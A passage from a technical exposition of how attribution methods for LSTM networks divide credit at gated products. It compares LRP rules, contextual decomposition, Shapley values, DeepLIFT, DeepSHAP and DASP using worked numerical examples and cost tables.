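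That failure could mean that the network had memorised whole sequences without connecting the opening symbol to the closing one. Saphra and Lopez used CD to check. With only the opening symbol in focus, the network trained on familiar scaffolds did connect the two, and it did so earlier in training than the other network, even on new scaffolds. But its prediction for a known scaffold also depended on the scaffold. For eight-symbol scaffolds, its probability for the closing symbol rose substantially with each symbol they added to the focus, whereas the other network needed little more than the opening symbol. DI between the opening symbol and the scaffold was also much higher in the familiar case and grew throughout training.

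Faster learning alone would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a predictable scaffold produces smaller errors and so interferes less with the training signal for the rule. Saphra and Lopez confirm this by measuring the gradients. The case for learning from short to long therefore depends mainly on the CD and DI results. Saphra and Lopez also caution that a memorised string of random symbols may not behave like a predictable phrase in natural language.

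CD's treatment of the forget gate also limits DI. In the example of the gate that stays open for ten words, let group $A$ be the phrase and group $B$ the ten words. When only $A$ is in focus, 3% of its contribution remains in β, compared with 60% when both are in focus. If $B$ adds nothing of its own, DI for this unit is about 0.95, close to the value for a pair whose joint contribution is almost all interaction, even though $B$ has only helped the network retain $A$. Some of the high DI between an opening symbol and a familiar scaffold could be retention of this kind, though the extra retention would still be something the network had learned about the scaffold.

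GCD's IN set would remove this effect, because it credits $A$ with everything the forget gate preserves, but it would also remove the rest of the interaction. In the running example, the focal input and the context have IN scores of 0.43 and −0.15 without the intercept product. Their joint score is 0.28, which equals the sum of the two because the rule has already assigned both mixed terms.

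## Dividing a product between gate and signal

CD and GCD move forwards through a text and sort cross-terms at every word. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network until every input has a share. At a gated product, LRP needs a rule to divide a single number, the product's relevance, between the gate and the signal, rather than a way to sort cross-terms.

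### Passing relevance backwards

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015. The score of the class under study becomes the relevance of its output unit, and the other output units get zero. LRP then divides the relevance $R_k$ of each unit $k$ among the units $j$ that feed into it, and each unit adds up what it receives:

$$
\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}.
$$

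The first equation is the conservation property. If it holds at every unit, the relevances in each layer add up to the score, and so do those of the inputs.

Most units compute a weighted sum $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, where $a_j$ is the value of unit $j$. The usual rule divides the relevance in proportion to the summands:

$$
R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k .
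$$

If a unit's value of 2 is the sum of 3 and −1, and its relevance is 0.5, the two inputs get 0.75 and −0.25. The small positive number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero and absorbs a little relevance. The intercept's share goes no further because no unit feeds into an intercept. As a result, the relevances of the words usually add up to somewhat less or more than the score.

At an activation function, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged. In effect, it divides the tanh of a sum among the summands in proportion to their values, the rule that gave shares of 9.97 and −9.87 for $\tanh(10-9.9)$. But LRP takes less compute than CD, because it scores every word of a text with one forward and one backward pass, whereas CD needs a separate pass for each word.

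### Four rules for a product

Let $g$ be the value of a gate, $s$ the value of its signal, and $R_p$ the relevance of their product $p = gs$. (Without a subscript, $g$ always means a gate. The candidate update, $g_t$ in the LSTM's equations, is a signal.) Four rules are in use:

| Rule | Relevance of the gate | Relevance of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ |
| Proportional split | $\frac{g}{g+s}R_p$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R_p$ |
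| Absolute-value split | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ |
| Equal split | $\frac12 R_p$ | $\frac12 R_p$ |

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) introduced signal-take-all. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used the proportional split to extend LRP to a translation network. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) gives both the proportional and the equal split, and presents a reinforcement learning method that spreads a delayed reward over the actions that led to it. Arras and colleagues added the absolute-value split as a variant in their 2019 comparison of explanation methods.

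All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation cannot decide between them.

### The case for giving the signal everything

Signal-take-all gives the gate no relevance, but Arras and colleagues argue that the forward pass already accounts for the gate's effect. The gate's value still affects how much relevance the signal receives. Suppose a memory cell holds 0.40, of which 0.08 is old content and 0.32 is a new product with a gate of 0.8 and a signal of 0.4. The rule for sums gives the product 80% of the cell's relevance, all of which goes to the signal. With a gate of 0.2, the product would be 0.08 and the signal would get only 50%.

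The rule also allows for some effects of context. In the sentiment network of the 2017 paper, the relevance of "not" and "n't" for the class "very negative" was positive before words such as "funny" or "good" and negative before "waste" or "horrible". The paper shows this in coloured example sentences but does not report how often it occurs.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give a more formal argument based on deep Taylor decomposition. This framework treats the relevance of a unit as a function of the values below it, finds a nearby root, a point where the function is zero, and expands the function around that root. The first-order terms of the expansion are the shares. With $z_g$ and $z_s$ for the sums inside the gate and the signal, they approximate the relevance of the product by

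$$
\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,c_p ,
$$

where $c_p$ is a constant that makes the approximation exact at the observed point. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root has $z_s = 0$. The nearest one keeps $z_g$ as it is. The first-order terms at this root are

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_g &= \sigma'(z_g)\,\tanh(0)\,c_p\,(z_g - z_g) = 0,\\
R_s &= \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh'(0)\,c_p\,(z_s - 0) = \sigma(z_g)\,z_s\,c_p .
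\end{aligned}
$$

The gate gets no relevance, as the rule requires. The signal's term matches the available relevance only if $z_s$ is close to $\tanh(z_s)$. When the signal $\tanh(z_s)$ is 0.4, $z_s$ is 0.424 and the term is 6% too large. At $z_s = 3$, the tanh has saturated at 0.995 and the term is three times the available relevance. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and note that the decomposition is exact if the network replaces the tanh with the identity or a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero).

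The argument also depends on where the expansion starts. The nearest root holds the gate at its actual value and changes only the signal, so none of the change in the product can be attributed to the gate. This choice of reference is defensible, but it assumes much of what the argument was meant to establish.

Signal-take-all does worst when only the gate responds to a word. Suppose the signal is 0.4 for every text because it depends only on its intercept, while the gate is 0.8 if the current word is "good" and 0.1 otherwise. The word raises the product from 0.04 to 0.32, but signal-take-all gives all the relevance to the signal's intercept and none to "good". Something similar happened in the 2019 chapter, in a small game where coins counted only after the player had collected a moneybag. Collecting the moneybag opened an input gate in the network, and signal-take-all gave the moneybag no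 credit.

Signal-take-all has a practical advantage that is separate from the argument from Taylor expansions. Because no relevance enters a gate, LRP never has to divide relevance among the summands inside the gate's sigmoid. Under the other three rules it does, and a gate whose summands cancel is still half open, so it can receive relevance. For example, a gate with summands of 1 and −0.99 has a value of about 0.5. If it receives a relevance of 0.16, the rule for sums, without a stabiliser, gives the summands shares of 16 and −15.84. Errors of this kind may contribute to the other rules' poor scores on standard LSTMs in later tests.

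### Splitting by size

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also use a Taylor expansion, but derive the proportional split from it. For two positive factors $x_1$ and $x_2$, they expand the product around the point $(a, a)$ and get the first-order terms $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$. The first factor's fraction of their sum is

$$
\frac{x_1 - a}{x_1 + x_2 - 2a},
$$

which approaches $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$ as $a$ goes to zero.

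This derivation has a gap. As $a$ shrinks, so do the first-order terms, and the second-order interaction term $(x_1-a)(x_2-a)$ makes up almost the whole product. With factors of 0.8 and 0.4 and $a = 0.01$, the first-order terms are 0.0079 and 0.0039, while the interaction is 0.3081, or 96% of the total 0.32. The rule divides this interaction using the ratio of the first-order terms, which make up only about 4% of the product.

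A factor's size also does not measure its effect on the product. A gate of 1 leaves its signal unchanged, yet if the signal is 0.1, the proportional split gives the gate 91% of the relevance. *RUDDER* also contains a logarithmic version, which rescales each factor $x$ to run from 0 to 1, gives it the weight $-\ln(1-x)$, and favours open gates even more. For a gate of 0.8 and a signal of 0.4, the gate's share rises from 67% to 76%, and a gate close to 1 receives nearly all the relevance.

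The worst problem arises with negative signals, which the derivation excludes but a tanh produces all the time. Let the gate be 0.8 and the signal −0.79, with a relevance equal to their product of −0.632. Since $g + s$ is only 0.01, the shares are

$$
R_g = \frac{0.8}{0.01}(-0.632) = -50.6, \qquad R_s = \frac{-0.79}{0.01}(-0.632) = 49.9 .
$$

They still add up to −0.632, but each is about 80 times as large in magnitude. Adding a stabiliser to the denominator helps only by discarding relevance. In the experiments for the 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues had to set the stabiliser $\epsilon$ to 0.2 for the proportional split, although 0.001 was enough for the other rules. In this example, a stabiliser of 0.2 reduces the shares to −2.41 and 2.38. These are still too large, and they add up to only −0.03, so 95% of the relevance is lost.

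The absolute-value split prevents the explosion, because its denominator is zero only if both factors are zero. Here it gives −0.318 and −0.314. It still has the other defect, which is that a fully open gate gets most of the credit for a weak signal.

### Why gradient times input counts a product twice

Gradient times input multiplies each unit's value by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In a linear sum, this recovers the summands exactly. For a product, the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor:

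$$
g\,\frac{\partial (gs)}{\partial g} + s\,\frac{\partial (gs)}{\partial s} = gs + sg = 2gs .
$$

Multiplying each factor by its ordinary gradient gives it credit for the whole product. A gate of 0.8 and a signal of 0.4 get 0.32 each, for a total of 0.64, and a product of $n$ factors is counted $n$ times. Occlusion with zero as the reference gives the same credit. Arras and colleagues reject the LRP results for recurrent networks in an earlier comparison by Ancona and colleagues because that comparison used ordinary gradients at the products and so broke conservation.

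In a real LSTM, the total is rarely exactly double the output, because the activations change it. For the same gate and signal, the sums before activation are 1.386 and 0.424. Multiplying these sums by their gradients gives 0.089 for the gate and 0.285 for the signal, for a total of 0.373. The sigmoid is flattening at 0.8, so its small gradient offsets most of the double counting. A total close to the output is therefore weak evidence that gradient times input has divided the products correctly.

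### What an absent gate is worth

The papers that proposed the four rules argue on grounds other than the Shapley value, but its two-player formula applies directly to a single product. Let $r_g$ and $r_s$ be the references of the gate and the signal. The four coalitions then have the values $r_g r_s$, $g r_s$, $r_g s$ and $gs$. The gate's share is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_g &= \tfrac12\,(g r_s - r_g r_s) + \tfrac12\,(gs - r_g s)\\
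&= \tfrac12\,(g - r_g)(s + r_s),
\end{aligned}
$$

and by the same steps the signal's share is

$$
\phi_s = \tfrac12\,(s - r_s)(g + r_g).
$$

Together they make $gs - r_g r_s$, the change from the reference product. If both references are zero, each share is $\frac12 gs$, which is the equal split. If the gate's reference is its own actual value and the signal's is zero, the gate gets 0 and the signal gets $gs$, which is signal-take-all. With the signal's reference at zero, a gate of 0.8 and a signal of 0.4 give:

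| Reference $r_g$ | Meaning of an absent gate | Gate's share | Signal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shut | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | all its summands are zero | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | as open as it is in this text | 0 | 0.32 |

The dispute between the equal split and signal-take-all thus depends on what an absent gate means. Someone who wants to know which content produced the score, given the network's routing, should hold the gates at their actual values. Finding which words determined that routing requires a reference that differs from the actual value. Zero is an odd choice of reference, because a sigmoid does not reach zero for any finite input. With no word input, a gate would equal 0.5, or $\sigma(b)$ if its intercept is kept.

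In the middle row, moving only the signal changes the product by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$, and moving only the gate changes nothing. The interaction between them is 0.12, which the Shapley value splits evenly. Ignoring the curvature of the activations, a Taylor expansion around a gate of 0.5 and a signal of zero would attribute the 0.20 to the signal and leave the 0.12 as a remainder.

The proportional split can also be written in this form, but only if the reference changes with the actual values of gate and signal. Such a reference does not represent any fixed idea of absence. Giving the gate two thirds of 0.32 with the signal's reference at zero would require a gate reference of −0.27, a value no sigmoid can take. If the gate's reference is zero instead, the signal's must be 0.13.

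*Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) shows how to use such shares inside LRP. It computes the Shapley values of a single neuron's inputs and multiplies them by the neuron's relevance divided by its value, so that relevance is conserved. For a product whose signal has a zero reference, this gives the gate the fraction $\frac12(1 - r_g/g)$ of the product's relevance $R_p$ and the signal the rest.

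The conversion and all four rules fail when a gate is fully shut. If a later word closes the forget gate, the product is zero, so the rule for sums assigns it no relevance and there is nothing to divide. The Shapley shares are still informative. With a gate of 0, a gate reference of 0.5 and a signal of 0.4, the signal gets 0.10 and the gate gets −0.10. A method can give the negative share to the word that caused the network to forget only if it divides differences from a reference instead of the relevance of the product.

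Integrated gradients gives the same shares for a single product. For the gate, the straight path from the references to the actual values gives

$$
(g-r_g)\int_0^1 \bigl[r_s + t(s-r_s)\bigr]\,dt = \tfrac12\,(g-r_g)(s+r_s).
$$

Averaging the gradient along the line corrects the double counting that comes from using only the gradient at the end. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) connects the two methods more generally by cutting each player's move from reference to actual value into small steps and treating every step as a player. As the steps become finer, the Shapley values approach an integral of the gradient along the diagonal. Both methods take the reference as given, so their agreement does not show which reference to use.

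Changing the reference can change the ranking of the inputs. In an eight-input example from *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), the last input has a Shapley value of 0 when the references are zero and 2.26, the largest of all, when they are the inputs' means.

### The running example under each rule

In the nine-term example from the account of CD, the focal, context and intercept parts are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for the gate and 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 for the signal. Each rule first divides the product of 0.32 between the gate and the signal, then divides each unit's share among its parts in proportion to their values. Under signal-take-all, the focal input gets $0.32 \times 0.5/0.4 = 0.40$. Under the equal split, it gets $0.16 \times 0.3/0.8 = 0.06$ through the gate and $0.16 \times 0.5/0.4 = 0.20$ through the signal.

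| Rule | Gate | Signal | Focal input | Context | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Equal split | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Proportional split | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.13 |

The last three columns add up to 0.32 in each row, apart from rounding. The absolute-value split gives the same result as the proportional split here because both factors are positive. The focal input's credit almost doubles from the bottom row to the top, although the network and the factorisation are the same in both.

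The 0.40 is the whole gate times the focal part of the signal. GCD's IN set contains this 0.40 plus 0.03 and 0.04 from products with the candidate's intercept, for a total of 0.47.

The equal split also gives the exact Shapley value of a game with three players, the focal input, the context and the intercept, in which absent parts count as zero. Write $A_i$ for player $i$'s part of the gate and $B_i$ for its part of the signal. The term $A_iB_i$ needs only player $i$, who gets all of it. A mixed term such as $A_iB_j$ appears only when both players are present, and symmetry gives each of them half. Player $i$'s value is therefore

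$$
\phi_i = A_iB_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}(A_iB_j + A_jB_i) = \tfrac12\,(A_i\,s + g\,B_i).
$$

The two halves of the last expression are what player $i$ receives through the gate and through the signal. For the focal input, the whole expression equals $\frac12(0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.26$. The result holds for any number of players and any values, so for one product the equal split best deserves to be called the Shapley split.

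The two-player Shapley value for the same example was 0.375. The difference of 0.115 is entirely due to the intercept. In the three-player game, the intercept is credited with half of each of the two terms it forms with the focal input, 0.03 and 0.20. In the two-player game, the intercept is always present, so both terms are credited in full to the focal input.

These numbers are calculated from the factorised parts of the gate and the signal. LRP as published divides the sums inside the two units proportionally, so it would assign different amounts to the words even under the same product rule.

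### How DeepLIFT and SHAP treat products

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) runs the network once on a reference input, records the value of every unit, and then divides the output's change from its reference value among the changes in the inputs. Each connection has a multiplier, which is a unit's contribution divided by its change, and multipliers combine along a path as derivatives do in the chain rule.

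DeepLIFT has two rules for activations, Rescale and RevealCancel. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) interprets both as approximations to Shapley values. Rescale treats all the summands as one player and divides the result among them in proportion. RevealCancel treats the positive summands as one player and the negative summands as another, and computes the exact Shapley values for these two. For $\tanh(10 - 9.9)$, where each group has one member, RevealCancel would give 1.05 and −0.95 with zero references, avoiding the explosion that proportional division causes.

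Both rules apply to a nonlinear function of a weighted sum, but a gated product has a different form. According to Arras and colleagues, DeepLIFT was not designed for multiplicative connections, and its extension to recurrent networks was left open. In 2018, Poerner and colleagues extended it by combining Rescale with signal-take-all, which performed about as well as LRP in their tests.

Combining DeepLIFT with signal-take-all is somewhat inconsistent, because DeepLIFT compares each unit with its value on the reference input, while signal-take-all compares the gate with its own current value. Shapley shares of the product would let both factors use the values recorded on the reference input. In the example where only the gate responds to "good", the gate moves from 0.1 to 0.8 and the signal stays at 0.4. The gate then gets $\frac12 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.28$, which is the whole change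 the word caused, and the signal gets 0.

LRP is often described as a special case of DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee call the two equivalent when every unit's reference value is zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) limits the equivalence to ReLU networks with constrained intercepts. LSTMs do not meet these conditions, and no input makes the value of a sigmoid gate zero.

The SHAP library, which grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper, contains a version of DeepLIFT called DeepExplainer. According to the documentation, DeepExplainer averages over many background samples instead of using a single reference, and its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on those samples. According to comments in the source code, 100 samples give a good estimate of the average and 1,000 give a very good one, since the error shrinks with the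 square root of the number of samples.

The documentation does not state a rule for products. A proposed fix on GitHub shows that the TensorFlow version has a separate handler for each type of operation, so the multiplication handler determines how credit for a gate product is divided. Anyone using DeepExplainer on an LSTM should check that handler before comparing the results with LRP. If the handler averages over both orders, each background sample supplies its own $r_g$ and $r_s$, and the gate's credit is the mean of $\frac12(g - r_g)(s + r_s)$ over the samples. What counts as an absent gate would then depend on which background texts are used.

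### LSTMs that are easier to explain

Another approach changes the network so that the attribution depends less on the rule. Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed several such LSTMs for RUDDER, and the 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues develops them further.

The first change in the new designs is to fix the forget gate at 1, so that the cell only accumulates. Under signal-take-all, if the candidate update depends only on the current word, the relevance of an old update is proportional to its size multiplied by all the later forget gates, the same quantity $e_j$ that Murdoch and Szlam obtained by unrolling the cell. If every forget gate is 0.9, an update keeps 12% of its weight after 20 words. This decline correctly describes what the network has forgotten, but it makes the network unsuitable for tracing a reward back to an early action.

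The second change replaces the tanh of the candidate update with a sigmoid scaled by a constant. All the updates are then positive, so they cannot cancel, which removes the main source of huge shares of opposite sign. A negative intercept keeps the updates small by default. Without it, the memory would drift upwards with every word.

The third change separates content from control. The candidate update reads only the current input, and the gates read only the previous hidden state. With $u_t$ for the candidate update and positive constants $a_u$ and $a_h$, the simplest gated version is

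$$
\begin{aligned}
u_t &= a_u\,\sigma(W_u x_t + b_u)\\
i_t &= \sigma(V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
c_t &= c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t\\
h_t &= a_h \tanh(c_t) .
\end{aligned}
$$

This version has no output gate either, because an output gate can hide an input's contribution and reveal it many steps later. Since the cell starts at zero and only adds, LRP with signal-take-all gives the update at step $t$ the fraction

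$$
\frac{i_t u_t}{\sum_{\tau} i_\tau u_\tau}
$$

of the cell's relevance. Every fraction lies between 0 and 1.

A word can no longer open the gate for its own update, so signal-take-all misses nothing at that step, though it still misses the effect of earlier words on later gates, as in the moneybag example. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that a network may use its gates while the analyst assigns them no relevance. But in these networks both factors are positive, so the proportional split no longer explodes at the product. The analyst can therefore let some relevance flow through the gates. The deep Taylor argument for signal-take-all doesn't apply here, because a product of two sigmoids has no root.

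The most radical version also removes the input gate, which leaves $c_t = c_{t-1} + u_t$ and no product to divide. The 2019 chapter claims that even this network can solve sequential problems, because its units can specialise on different time steps. The equations do not support this for the final output, because each term in the sum depends on only one input, so reordering the inputs does not change the sum. The network could distinguish "not good" from "good not" only if the inputs encoded their positions.

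All these designs require training a new model, so they cannot explain an LSTM that is already in use. Arras and colleagues expect the simplified networks to solve the same problems as standard ones, possibly with more memory cells, but they leave a systematic study of what the simplified networks can represent to future research.

For RUDDER's main experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoided the product rules. They trained the LSTM to predict the final reward at every step and credited each step with the change in the prediction. These changes add up to the final prediction minus the starting one. This is a Shapley calculation with only one order, the order in which the inputs arrive. With the invented scores for "not good", the prediction goes from 0 to −0.2 after "not" and to −0.8 after "good". So "not" gets −0.2 and "good" gets −0.6, which includes the whole interaction because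 "good" comes last.

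## Comparing gate-level shares with Shapley values of the whole model

CD, GCD and LRP divide credit inside the network, one activation or product at a time. An analyst can also treat the whole network as a game in which the words are the players and the worth of a coalition is the network's output on only those words. Applying the Shapley rule at every gate and passing the shares down to the words usually gives each word a different score from its Shapley value in this game, though the totals are the same.

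### An input that reaches both gate and signal

Take a small model with two inputs,

$$
y = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)\cdot x_2 ,
$$

at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, with 0 as the reference for both. The first factor is a gate (with a ReLU in place of the sigmoid to keep the numbers simple) and the second is its signal. The input $x_2$ enters twice, as a word does in an LSTM when it helps to set the input gate and also supplies the candidate update.

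In the game of the whole model, $y$ is 0 when at most one input is present, because the gate stays shut, and 1 when both are present. Whichever input is added last raises $y$ from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

The gate-level calculation starts at the product of the gate and the signal. Both move from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. The gate opens only if both inputs are present, so its 0.5 splits into 0.25 for each input. The signal's 0.5 goes entirely to $x_2$. The final scores are 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.75 for $x_2$, which also add up to 1.

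The results differ because the product's game includes a case that no coalition of inputs can produce, in which the gate is open but the signal is absent. The gate opens only when $x_2$ is present, and then the signal is present too. The gate-level calculation treats the effects of $x_2$ on the gate and on the signal as if they could be switched on separately.

There is some reason to give $x_2$ extra credit, because near the actual input, lowering $x_2$ slightly reduces $y$ twice as fast as lowering $x_1$ by the same amount. Integrated gradients, which also uses only the function as a whole, gives 0.375 to $x_1$ and 0.625 to $x_2$. But these scores are not the Shapley values of the game in which each input is either present or absent.

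The two calculations agree for a single product if the gate and the signal are both plain sums of the inputs, because the equal split is then exact. Here they differ because there is a ReLU between the inputs and the product.

### Axioms that hold at each gate and fail for the network

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove by induction that propagating shares through a network preserves efficiency. If the shares at every stage add up to that stage's change from the reference, the scores at every level add up to the change in the final output. The proof doesn't require the shares at each stage to be Shapley values.

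Gate-level shares can violate symmetry. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ make the same marginal contribution to every coalition, yet one gets three times as much as the other. Symmetry also fails for $x_1x_2x_3$, which treats all its inputs alike. With all three inputs at 1, the whole-model values are one third each, but a network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives gate-level scores of ¼, ¼ and ½, and one that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives ½, ¼ and ¼. An LSTM has this nested structure, because its output gate multiplies a cell that already contains the product of the input gate and the candidate update.

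The two ways of writing $x_1x_2x_3$ also show that gate-level shares violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) lists it as a separate axiom and notes that LRP and DeepLIFT can violate it. Whole-model Shapley values satisfy it because they depend only on the network's outputs.

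The null-player property holds only in a weak form. An input with no connection to the output gets zero, but an input whose effects cancel may get a nonzero score. Suppose the small model also subtracts its gate, so that its output is $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)\cdot x_2 - \max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$. This is 0 for all four coalitions, so neither input ever changes the output, but the gate-level scores are −0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

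Additivity is safer to assume. If the network's last step adds the outputs of two separate parts, the scores for the whole network are generally the sums of the scores for the parts.

### The cost of exact values

Shapley values of the whole model avoid these failures, but an exact calculation needs the model's output for every coalition of inputs. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 inputs. The table compares how many runs each method needs to score every word of a text. The sampling row assumes 100 random orders, and DASP is the approximation Ancona and colleagues propose.

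| Method | Runs for $n$ words | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion |
| Sampling, 100 orders | about $100n$ | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| DASP | $n^2$ | 400 | 1,600 |
| CD | $n$ | 20 | 40 |
| LRP | one forward, one backward | 2 | 2 |

A DASP run takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary run, and a CD pass also has to factorise every gate.

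Reusing work between coalitions reduces the computation needed for exact Shapley values, but it still grows exponentially with the number of words. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes this reuse for language models, which can store their internal results for a shared beginning of the text and process only the rest. In an LSTM, the stored result is just the hidden and cell states after the shared words. For 20 words, this reduces the work for all coalitions from about 21 million LSTM steps to 2.1 million, but 40 words still require more than two trillion.

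Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that computing exact Shapley values with a fixed reference is coNP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU activations. Therefore, no algorithm can compute them in polynomial time for all such networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about any particular trained network, and it does not cover LSTMs.

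The same paper shows that multiplication alone doesn't cause the difficulty. A weighted automaton reads a sequence by multiplying its state by one matrix per symbol, with no activation functions, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that its Shapley values take only polynomial time. One way to see why is to let $s_{t,k}$ be the sum of the automaton's states after $t$ symbols, over all ways of keeping $k$ of these symbols and replacing the others with their references. Then

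$$
s_{t,k} = s_{t-1,k-1}\,A_{x_t} + s_{t-1,k}\,A_{x'_t},
$$

where $A_{x_t}$ is the matrix for the actual symbol and $A_{x'_t}$ the matrix for its reference. Only 860 such updates cover all the coalitions of a 40-symbol text. The shortcut fails for an LSTM, which applies σ and tanh between steps.

### Sampling whole runs

The simplest approximation adds the words one at a time in random orders and averages the change each word causes. It needs no assumption about products, because the network runs as usual and includes a word's effects on gate and signal together. But it can't show which gate produced an effect.

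The estimates are unbiased but noisy, and longer inputs need more runs. Ancona and colleagues ran about 800,000 sampling iterations for each of 50 DNA sequences, each 200 letters long, to get reliable reference values. KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs of sampled coalitions. On images of handwritten digits, it approached the reference values more slowly than plain sampling did.

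*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the amount that such a regression has to learn. Any game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped with the players outside it, and an even part, which stays the same. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part,

$$
v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac12\bigl[v(S) - v(N\setminus S)\bigr],
$$

so the estimator, OddSHAP, fits nothing else. With the invented scores for "not good", the odd part is 0.4 for the empty input, −0.6 for "not", 0.6 for "good" and −0.4 for both. It gives "good" the correct value of $\frac12[(0.6-0.4) + (-0.4+0.6)] = 0.2$. But the interaction calculated from these four numbers is zero, although the full game has an interaction of −1.6. For any pair of words, the interaction lies entirely in the even part, so an estimator built this way can't also report it.

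### Passing shares or averages through the layers

DeepSHAP avoids repeated runs by combining Shapley values of the network's components. Let $u_k$ be the value of unit $k$ on the actual input, $u'_k$ its value on the reference input, and $\phi_{jk}$ the share of unit $j$ in the change $u_k - u'_k$. The credit of unit $j$ is then

$$
\psi_j = \sum_k \phi_{jk}\,\frac{\psi_k}{u_k - u'_k}.
$$

The fraction is DeepLIFT's multiplier for unit $k$. Every input to the unit gets credit at this rate, as if the rest of the network were linear. In the small model, this turns the gate's credit of 0.5 into 0.25 for $x_2$, without adjusting for $x_2$ also supplying the signal. Chen, Lundberg and Lee show that the result is exact if every stage is linear. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* makes the general objection that the chain rule doesn't hold for Shapley values, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley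 value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators for this reason.

When $u_k = u'_k$, DeepSHAP sets the fraction to 0, which can make the scores jump. Suppose two words add 1 and −1 to a gate's sum, the reference sum is 0, and the signal is always 0.4. The gate is 0.5 whether both words are present or both are absent, so both words get a score of zero. Their Shapley values for the whole model are 0.092 and −0.092. If the second word adds −0.999 instead, the fraction is 0.4, and exact Shapley shares inside the gate give scores of about 0.092 and −0.092.

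Chen, Lundberg and Lee use DeepLIFT's Rescale rule within neural networks, but it doesn't cover gated products. Applying DeepSHAP to an LSTM therefore requires an added product rule, and the attributions depend on what that rule assumes about an absent gate. In their tests on other kinds of models, DeepSHAP was at least ten times as fast as methods that rerun the whole model, and about as good at finding the features whose removal changed the output most. They recommend it for debugging and for suggesting hypotheses. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to let a method with stronger guarantees run to completion or to use an interpretable model.

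Deep approximate Shapley propagation (DASP), by Ancona and colleagues, passes means and variances through the network instead of shares. It considers all coalitions of one size at a time. If $k$ of $N$ inputs are present at random, their weighted sum is roughly normally distributed, with mean $k\mu$ and variance $k\sigma^2\frac{N-k}{N-1}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $N$ weighted inputs. DASP carries this mean and variance through every layer, once with the input under study present and once without it. The difference between the mean outputs is that input's average contribution to coalitions of size $k$. Averaging these contributions over all sizes gives the input's approximate Shapley value.

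Ancona and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs, which took 262,144 runs for each of 100 test examples. DASP came closer to these values than the DeepLIFT variants, integrated gradients and occlusion, even when it used only a few coalition sizes. Sampling needed considerably more runs to do better than DASP. DASP also did better than the fast methods on DNA sequences and handwritten digits.

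None of these networks was recurrent. The paper derives formulas for weighted sums, ReLU and max pooling, and leaves recurrent networks to future research. The version it tests treats the units of a layer as independent, which would be a problem for a gated product. Suppose a word is present in half the coalitions, and sets both a gate and its signal to 1 when present and to 0 when absent. The mean of the product is 0.5, but multiplying the two means gives 0.25. A version for LSTMs would have to track how gates and signals vary together. Shapley explanation networks, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* also reviews, instead change the architecture so that each hidden unit has few enough inputs for its exact Shapley values to take little compute.

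### Does contextual decomposition approximate Shapley values?

The small model provides a simple check of Kersten and colleagues' claim that CD approximates Shapley values. The table uses the intercept-first convention for CD and GCD.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, whole model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value at each gate | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| CD | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
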